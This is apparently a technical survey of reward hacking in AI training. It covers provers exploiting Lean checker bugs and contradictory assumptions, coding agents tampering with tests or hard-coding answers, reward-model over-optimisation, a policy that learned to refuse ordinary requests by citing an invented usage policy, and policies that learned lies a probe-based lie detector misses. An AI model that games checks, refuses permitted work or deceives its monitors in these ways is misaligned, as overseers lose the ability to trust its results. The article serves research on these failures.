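Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything can be proved from them. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned a repeating sequence whose shortest period is *N*. The Lean version assumed that no number below *N* is a period. But zero is below *N*, and it counts as a period because shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it. No sequence satisfies the assumption, so a prover can "prove" whatever the problem asks for.

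DeepSeek's developers reported in a revised version of their paper that their model had exploited contradictory assumptions in a CombiBench problem. The revision came up in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat site. Training on such problems rewards a model for finding the contradiction, which is valid logic but not the skill developers want.

People therefore still have to read the statements, which is much less work than reading the proofs. In the release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation has to examine twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

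A prover can also make a theorem easier by adding *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. If one of these axioms is the theorem itself, a one-line proof that cites it will pass. Ordinary Lean proofs need only three standard axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a developer can reject proofs that use nonstandard ones. Lean also has a placeholder, *sorry*, that marks a gap to fill later. It should appear in the list as the axiom `sorryAx`.

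Listing axioms doesn't catch every trick. In Jiang's thread, David Xu redefined the notation for square roots so that √*x* meant *x*, then proved that √2 = 2. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because under the new definition the theorem meant only that 2 = 2. SafeVerify caught the change by comparing the theorem with a reference copy that the submission could not alter. The Lean community has since released a tool, *comparator*, for checking untrusted proofs.

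### A prover that exploited a bug

DeepSeek's original report contained an odd result. Besides its main model, which has 671 billion weights, the company had trained a smaller one with 7 billion. The table shows how many of the 658 university mathematics competition problems in PutnamBench each model solved with 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
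|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion weights | 16 | 49 |

Written reasoning helped the large model but seemed to hurt the small one. Without it, the small model solved 13 problems that the large model had not. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. They noted that the small model often used a function called `Cardinal.toNat`, and they printed two of its proofs.

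On 1 May 2025 Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both proofs relied on a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. This tactic searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. If it finds none that completes the proof, it fills the gap with *sorry*, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains why no warning appeared. Lean sorts its types into levels, and `Cardinal.toNat` moves a proof from one level to another. When a proof combined such a move with `apply?`, Lean 4.9.0 did not report the *sorry*. It also left the theorem out of its record of proved theorems and never sent it to the kernel, so the kernel did not accept a false proof. DeepSeek's software apparently checked only the messages from Lean's outer layers and counted the absence of a warning as a pass.

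If training used the same software, every such proof earned the full reward. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this explains the small model's surprising lead. This is plausible, but confirming it would require counting how often the trick appeared before and after training.

Other readers checked the 439 proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F and found one more that used the bug. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, rechecked the large model's 49 solutions with SafeVerify, and all passed. But two of the Lean statements were mistranslations that made the problems much easier, and after he corrected them the total fell to 47.

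According to posts in Jiang's thread, the revised report admits that the small model used the bug on several PutnamBench problems but says the large one did not, which one participant doubted. The new version credits the large model with one fewer miniF2F problem than before, and the released files no longer include the faulty proof.

Lean's developers fixed the bug in later versions. Even in version 4.9.0, running `#print axioms` would have exposed the false proofs by producing an error that the theorems did not exist.

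Even when a proof checker's kernel is sound, a gap in the software around it can let incomplete proofs pass. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench without training it further. Some of its proofs compiled and passed the usual scan for *sorry* but still depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses to stand in for a missing proof. An audit of the axioms removed 4 such proofs when the model had 32 attempts per problem and 8 when it had 128. With a tree search that used Lean's verdict to decide where to look next, the audit removed 11 and 19. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to the search method, but in both settings more attempts produced more false passes.

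Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available check in the reward. A developer who applies it just to the finished model may find the false proofs, but only after paying for training that rewarded them.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is also a program, and in July 2026 its developers fixed two bugs that could make it accept any statement as proven, true or false. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting that bug required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and that comparator was unaffected.

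The other bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It contained no *sorry*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days later. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

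The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this bug worked even when users checked proofs with comparator. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the bug. A false proof is less likely to pass two independent checkers than one, but Kumar showed that it could pass both by combining the kernel bug with a different bug in nanoda.

Flaws outside the kernel have continued to appear. In September the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in how Lean cuts up strings that allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits stresses in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that the kernel's soundness was not in question.

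In all three cases, people were looking for flaws or building exploits, not training a prover. But AI helped each time, so a capable model in training might find such a bug by itself. Because a proof term is a permanent record, developers can limit the damage by fixing the bug, running the corrected kernel on every old proof, and discarding those that fail.

### Programs that pass the tests

A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Suppose a task asks for a yes-or-no answer about a number, and the correct answers to the tests are as unpredictable as coin flips. With three tests, the chance that all the correct answers are the same is one in four, and a program that always gives that answer will then pass. With 20 tests, the chance is about one in 500,000. But if the model can read the tests, adding more doesn't help, because it can write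 a program that stores 20 answers as easily as three.

Coding agents can edit files and run commands, which gives them more ways to game a test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents agents that changed tests or expected outputs, fitted their code to visible tests, or reasoned about how the grader worked when choosing what to submit. The cases vary in seriousness. One counts as tampering because the agent created a new test file despite an instruction about modifying tests.

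*EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. On 145 clearly stated problems, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and 0%. On nine ambiguous problems, meaning ones whose tests rejected some solutions that fit the description, the agents did this four, three and two times (44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%).

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference is large. It suggests that test suites encourage cheating when they reject reasonable solutions, as well as when they accept wrong ones. If a reasonable solution fails, copying the expected answers may be the easiest way to pass. Clearer problems and fairer tests could therefore reduce cheating without an added detector.

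*EvilGenie* found no significant change in cheating rates over time. Models that solved more problems generally cheated less, but the paper can't rule out that models now cheat on harder tasks instead. The rates also describe agents that have finished training, so they may not apply to a model still training on the tests.

Hidden tests help expose cheating because a program with stored answers will usually fail on new inputs. A bug can cause the same failure, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't count every such failure as reward hacking. It shows the model up to three tests per problem, then has a monitor check the code for copied values or constant answers. The hacking rate is the share of confirmed cheats among programs that pass the visible tests.

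*SpecBench* (2026) applies hidden tests to longer software projects. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden ones check whether the features work together. The causes of the gap between the two pass rates range from features that fail to share data to lookup tables containing the answers to the visible tests.

The same comparison works during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models for 500 steps on programming tasks, using a test runner with known leaks as the reward. A stricter runner scores the same programs but never affects the reward. If the gap between the two pass rates grows, the model is earning reward for programs that fail the stricter runner.

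Developers can instead put the hidden tests in the reward. The model can't see these tests, so it can't copy their answers, and a program written to pass only the visible tests loses its advantage. But training now favours any program that passes the hidden tests, even if it fails on inputs they don't cover. Because the hidden tests are now part of training, developers need another held-out set to evaluate the result. Some developers also add monitors that look for cheating, but the model can learn to evade those too.

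### Programs with proofs

A proof that a program is correct can cover every input, not just those in a test suite. In Dafny, a language built for such proofs, a programmer writes a specification, which states what must be true of a function's inputs and what must then be true of its result. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification. If the specification is too weak, a useless program can meet it.

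*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a case where the verifier's passes were correct, but the tasks did not require useful programs. One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the returned value not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 would pass. During training, the model's programs quickly became short and repetitive. The model also earned partial reward for code that built without verifying, and it drifted towards templates for such code.

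The problem is worse when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trains models to write specifications for existing code, and one of its rewards depends on whether the Dafny verifier finds the two consistent. A condition that is always true is consistent with any code. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward if the model writes such an empty condition, changes the code, or tells the verifier to assume something without proof. If empty conditions were rewarded, an empty specification that verifies could get a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails, and training might take many updates to recover.

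These rules block known tricks but can't catch every weak specification. A rule that rejects the condition "true" might still accept "the result is either negative or not negative", which is also always true. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead keeps the specification fixed, so the model can't make its task easier by rewriting it. A separate audit examines the submitted program and can overrule the verifier.

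A fixed specification can still leave something out. An article on kirancodes.me describes automated testing of lean-zip, a ZIP archive program with correctness proofs written in Lean. The archive reader used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a malicious archive could stop the program from working. A crafted 156-byte file could also trigger a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. According to a passage from the article quoted on Hacker News, the proofs covered neither bug. Nobody had specified how the archive reader should handle a false size, and the proofs assumed that the software running the program was correct.

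## Learned reward models under optimisation

Nobody has written a formal specification of a helpful answer or a good short story, so no proof checker or test suite can recognise one. Developers instead collect people's judgements of responses and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model is usually a language model modified to give a prompt and response a single numerical score. Developers then train another model, the policy, to earn high scores from it. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A reward model is not sound, because at best it is right on average about responses like those that people judged. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that are less and less like the judged ones.

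### From comparisons to a score

A person who labels data for a reward model usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects these choices to scores. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y*₀ to *y*₁ is

P(*y*₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₀))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities.

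The reward model's loss covers only responses that somebody compared, and in most cases the policy wrote those before its own training began. The score for any other text is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy trained on its scores will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping.

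### A model that stands in for people

To measure when this starts to happen, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge new responses, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion weights against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

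They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, and most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising, which the researchers call *over-optimisation*. They describe the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score is

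*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how steeply the gain rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but tested one on new data. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

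### When further selection does harm

A worked example needs the KL divergence of best-of-*n* selection. Rank every response the policy might write by its proxy score, and let *u* be the share of responses that a given one beats. For a single random response, *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of *n* has a rank below *u* only if all *n* responses do, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. Its probability density is therefore *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and this is also the factor by which selection makes a response of rank *u* more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. Among them log *u* averages −1/*n*, so

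KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) · (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *n* = 1 there is no selection and the divergence is 0. For large *n* it is close to log *n* − 1.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gain is *d* − 0.25*d*². It peaks at *d* = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5*d*, is zero. There the gain is 1 and the KL divergence is 4, so log *n* is about 5 and *n* is about 150. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 4, where the divergence is 16, log *n* is about 17, and *n* is about 24 million.

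| Responses compared (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing among ten responses captures 83% of the available gain in quality, and going past the optimum to 1,000 loses little. At 24 million, the selected response is on average no better than a single response from the policy, although its proxy score is higher than with any smaller number of responses.

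With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = 3, at *d* ≈ 20 and a KL divergence of about 400, and returns to zero at *d* ≈ 55. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method, so this comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is safer. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence to make the same progress, because some of its changes to the policy increase the divergence without affecting either score. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another.

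### Why the tail of the error matters

Normally distributed error causes only a weak Goodhart effect, so it would not make the curve turn down. If the gold score is also normal, with the same variance as the error and independent of it, a response that scores 4 above the mean on the proxy is on average 2 above the mean on the gold model, and one that scores 8 above is on average 4 above. Gao and colleagues link this regressional effect to α. They attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which the policy produces text unlike the reward model's training data.

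Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can limit such errors. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The answer depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

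They prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an average reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the starting policy is as close to zero as one likes. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. To raise the average by at least 10, for instance, it can give a total probability of about 10/*t* to responses that score above *t*. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for a heavy tail and for a light one.

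| Threshold *t* | Probability moved | KL cost if P(score > *t*) = 1/*t*³ | KL cost if P(score > *t*) = e<sup>−*t*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra reward stays near 10 however the policy obtains it. With the heavy tail, it falls towards zero as the policy exploits rarer and more extreme responses. If the extreme scores come from error, the true value hardly changes, because nearly every response is the same as before. Kwa et al. call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

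The theorem assumes that the average reward under the starting policy is finite and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it normally does in RLHF. It does not assume that error and true value are independent. It proves only that these policies exist, and its authors think training is more likely to produce both high reward and high divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if *V* and the error *X* are light-tailed and independent, and *V* has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail if the error depends on *V*. In one of their examples, *V* follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when *V* lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of *V*. Yet the highest total scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses,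 because only those have any error, so selecting harder cannot push the typical true value above 1.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and his co-authors examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. One test on random token strings was ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation that researchers have observed. They suspect it happens because error and true value are dependent, with high-error responses also tending to be bad.

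Future rewards could have heavier tails, especially if they measure something like trading profits. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy much more heavily for making a rare response many times likelier. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits how much reward a policy can gain, even for a broad family of heavy tails. Best-of-*n* selection also limits the gain, because it can make no response more than *n* times as likely.

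### What a KL penalty achieves

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect the result. A penalty narrows the range of policies that training can reach, but training still maximises the same flawed reward within that range.

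Later measurements mostly agree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with current models and found that a KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies with five strengths of a similar restraint. The weakest restraint produced the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 on a chess-style Elo scale, compared with 357 for the strongest. Within the range tested, a tight restraint mainly stopped the policy from improving.

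A KL penalty can preserve bad behaviour. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training alone reduced cheating. Adding a strong KL penalty cancelled that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the policy to its original mixture of honest and dishonest passes. Such a penalty helps only if the original mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked fairly well, but that penalising large gradients worked better, especially when the reward model was weak.

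### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one model's mistakes may not score well on the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, giving each model different random starting weights in its final layer and a different data order. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance.

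Suppose four of the five reward models score a response 0 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 10. Averaging the scores gives 2, so the policy is still rewarded for the mistake. Taking the lowest score gives 0. The third method subtracts the weighted variance from the average. The variance here is 16, so with a weight of 0.5, the value that worked best in the experiments, this method gives 2 − 8 = −6. If all five models mistakenly score the response 10, all three methods return 10.

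The researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, while the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and eliminated it once the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final performance.

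These results cover a limited amount of optimisation. The five models were also all built from the same pretrained model, so they probably make some of the same errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a supporting finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately from a different random start. This takes far more compute than training five copies of a final layer.

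### Fresh labels and more labels

Developers can also follow the policy as it moves. They pause training, ask people to compare the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, and each round follows a fresh copy of the curve, the gain is

*k* · (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

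Refreshing the labels therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the gain. In the worked example, at *d* = 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 5 to about 12. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to the total distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a gold reward model of 7 billion weights. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design they tried.

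The best design kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from its original weights each time. The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and that design did worst. It over-optimised in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each round was long enough for the policy to over-optimise, whereas the formula works best if developers stop before that point. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the formula, but it shows that new labels may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old ones.

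More labels at the outset help too, but with steeply diminishing returns. The 2022 experiments found no simple rule for the amount of data, beyond a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models barely did better than guessing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule. For *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

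√min(log *M*, *K*).

The proof treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. When the budget *K* is small, the gain grows with √*K*, much like the early part of the 2022 curves. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to support further selection. A developer should therefore let the budget grow only as fast as log *M*.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on *M*, the number of comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99% of the variation in the peak score. The trend persisted when a third of the labels were flipped at random. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak score by only about 40%, and doubling the peak score reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.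 The experiments used best-of-*n* selection and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing on policies whose weights change during training.

### Larger reward models and fallible gold models

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxy reward models consistently had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later and reached a higher peak. Later work has supported this. Liu and colleagues trained reward models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights on labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The larger ones generally delayed over-optimisation and raised the peak, but every policy was over-optimising severely by the end of training. Raychev and colleagues found that enlarging the reward model still helped even when it was already larger than the policy.

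There is less support for a related hypothesis, that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. The 2022 experiments supported it weakly, and Raychev and his co-authors found evidence against it. They saved copies of a reward model as it trained, and the copy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test comparisons trained a better policy than a later copy that agreed on 82.3%. They also compared reward models that answer immediately with ones that reason first. The reasoning models were more accurate on test comparisons at every size, but the models that answer immediately produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight pairings.

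The 2022 finding about policy size is also less secure. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggested that larger policies don't exploit a reward model sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this rests on only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In Raychev's experiments with a reasoning reward model, a policy of 8 billion weights peaked after about 130 training steps and one of 4 billion after about 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended, after about 460 steps. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so they may be compatible with the 2022 result.

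All these experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth, which is safe only while the policy cannot fool the gold model too. Liu and his co-authors found a case where it could. When they trained reward models to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, the policies' gold scores climbed throughout training and over-optimisation seemed to disappear. But when they read the responses, they found that a Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, by citing a usage policy it had made up, and then to add a note praising its own refusal. This also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold model's instructions to include a warning about this pattern didn't help.

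Raychev and his co-authors found a milder warning sign. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line. When a different, larger model compared policies trained with the two kinds of reward model, it chose the one the gold model rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases.

Replacing the gold model with people would not remove the problem entirely, because people can also be fooled. Gao and his co-authors mention a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to make movements that only appeared to grasp it, and the people watching approved.

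## A lie detector used to label training data

People who compare answers to train a reward model can mistake a confident lie for a good answer, and training then rewards the lie. Experts who check the facts would catch more lies, but they cost more. One compromise is to run a lie detector over the answers and send only the flagged ones to an expert. Cundy and Gleave call this *scalable oversight via lie detectors* (SOLiD). In their tests, it produced either an honest model or one that told lies the detector missed, depending on how many lies the detector caught and how the model was trained.

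### How the detector changes the labels

Cundy and Gleave used several commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, a user asks an AI assistant a question that touches on an awkward background fact the assistant knows. In one example, a faulty filter has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Every conversation has a truthful answer, which in this example admits the fault, and a deceptive one, which denies it.

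The detector is a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. It takes the activations *h* in the model's middle layer at the end of an answer and computes

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

This is *logistic regression*. Cundy and Gleave fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on 5% of the conversations, using the true labels. The detector flags an answer when the probability exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. The detector flagged 0.1% of truthful answers when set to catch about 68% of the lies, 1% when set to catch 91%, and over 10% when set to catch more than 99%.

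Simulated labellers then compared the two answers in most of the remaining conversations. A lie that the detector missed had a reward of 2, the truth had 1, and a detected lie had −1. These values represent a cheap labeller who prefers a plausible lie to the truth and an expert who strongly prefers the truth. The Bradley–Terry formula turns them into choices, so that an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but the formula gives 12%.)

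The detector has no further role in training. The policy never receives its scores or its gradient, so it can learn about the detector's blind spots only from which lies were preferred in the training data. The detector also reads the activations of the original Llama model, even when it scores answers from the trained policy, so the policy can evade it only by changing its wording. A probe on the policy's own activations during reinforcement learning would also create pressure to change those activations.

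### Learning from fixed answers or from new ones

Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the winning answers, which gave them a reference model π₀. They then continued training with either DPO or GRPO.

DPO, short for *direct preference optimisation*, learns from the pairs in the dataset. If *y*<sub>w</sub> is the winning answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the losing one, its basic loss is

*L* = −log σ( β log[π(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/π₀(*y*<sub>w</sub>)] − β log[π(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/π₀(*y*<sub>l</sub>)] ),

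where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The loss falls as the policy π gives the winner a higher probability than π₀ did, or the loser a lower one. DPO needs no separate reward model.

GRPO, or *group relative policy optimisation*, needs a reward model, which Cundy and Gleave trained on the same preferences. Here the policy writes eight answers to each question, and an answer's *advantage* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

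Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose seven of the eight answers are truthful and score 1, and the eighth is a lie that scores 2 because it resembles lies the detector missed. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the lie has an advantage of about 2.6 and each truthful answer about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces the lie, and similar lies will appear more often in later groups. These lies can include wording found nowhere in the dataset.

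### How often the trained models lied

Before this training, the Llama model lied in 22% of its answers. It typically lied when the lie was harmless, or when the background described outsiders who had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie.

GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught more than 90% of the lies in the dataset. When it caught fewer than about 70%, more than 85% of the policy's answers were lies. The change was abrupt, but the paper is inconsistent about where it happened, giving about 75% and 70% in the main text and 60% in an appendix. DPO policies lied gradually more as the detector got weaker, but the rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. In one set of 100 test questions, a GRPO policy lied 8% of the time when trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and another lied 93% of the time when trained with a detector that caught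 57%. On the same questions, a DPO policy trained with a detector that caught 82% lied 15% of the time.

The KL penalty strongly affected GRPO when the detector caught about 70% of lies. With the penalty coefficient β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, every answer followed one template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". As β rose, lying fell towards zero because the penalty kept the policy close to a mostly honest reference model. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. DPO policies trained with such a detector lied less than 10% of the time at every β tested.

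Cundy and Gleave also compared policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. All three sizes were mostly honest with detectors above 90%, but the results were too noisy to show a trend.

### What random misses would predict

A short calculation shows how much lying to expect if the detector's misses were random. Suppose it catches every lie with the same probability *t*, whatever the wording. A lie then earns on average

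2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, which is more than a lie would get once *t* passes one third. At *t* = 0.7, a lie would get −0.1. In the experiment, however, most of the GRPO policy's answers were lies until *t* reached about 0.7.

The policy learned from a reward model fitted to preferences rather than directly from these rewards, but this hardly changes the prediction. If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would win a share 0.73(1 − *t*) + 0.12*t* of its comparisons with the truth. Above *t* ≈ 0.38, that share is below half, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish missed lies from detected ones should favour the truth.

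If the detector instead misses a particular kind of lie more than two-thirds of the time, telling that kind of lie increases the model's expected reward, even if the detector catches 70% of lies overall.

The same formula shows why a developer might accept this risk. In an example from Cundy and Gleave's appendix, one in ten of 120,000 answers is a lie. Experts would check about 3,000 answers to find 300 lies for fitting a detector, then check the roughly 15,000 answers it flags. If they instead checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch 15% of the lies, and lying would still earn an average reward of about 1.5. The detector catches 80% of the lies, which lowers that average to −0.4, provided the policy doesn't learn which lies the detector misses.

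### Whether the policy learned which lies pass

The policy trained with the 57% detector gives the clearest evidence that it did. If it had told lies like those in the dataset, the detector would have flagged more than half of them, but almost all its answers scored below the threshold.

The detector mostly responds to whether an answer is true, but it also responds to phrasing, so it can miss a lie that is worded like a truthful answer. In one conversation, a virtual museum has invented a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified it. The detector gave the dataset's deceptive answer a 0.99999 probability of being a lie. Cundy and Gleave then wrote their own lie using words that are common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", and the probability fell to 0.07. A GRPO policy's flat lie about verified data scored 0.12, and a more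 evasive answer scored 0.0006.

Giving the reward model direct information about which lies the detector had missed made the problem worse. Cundy and Gleave did this by training it on the actual rewards instead of the preferences. Policies trained with this reward model lied unless the detector caught about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. This result would be expected if the policy learns about the detector's blind spot through the reward model.

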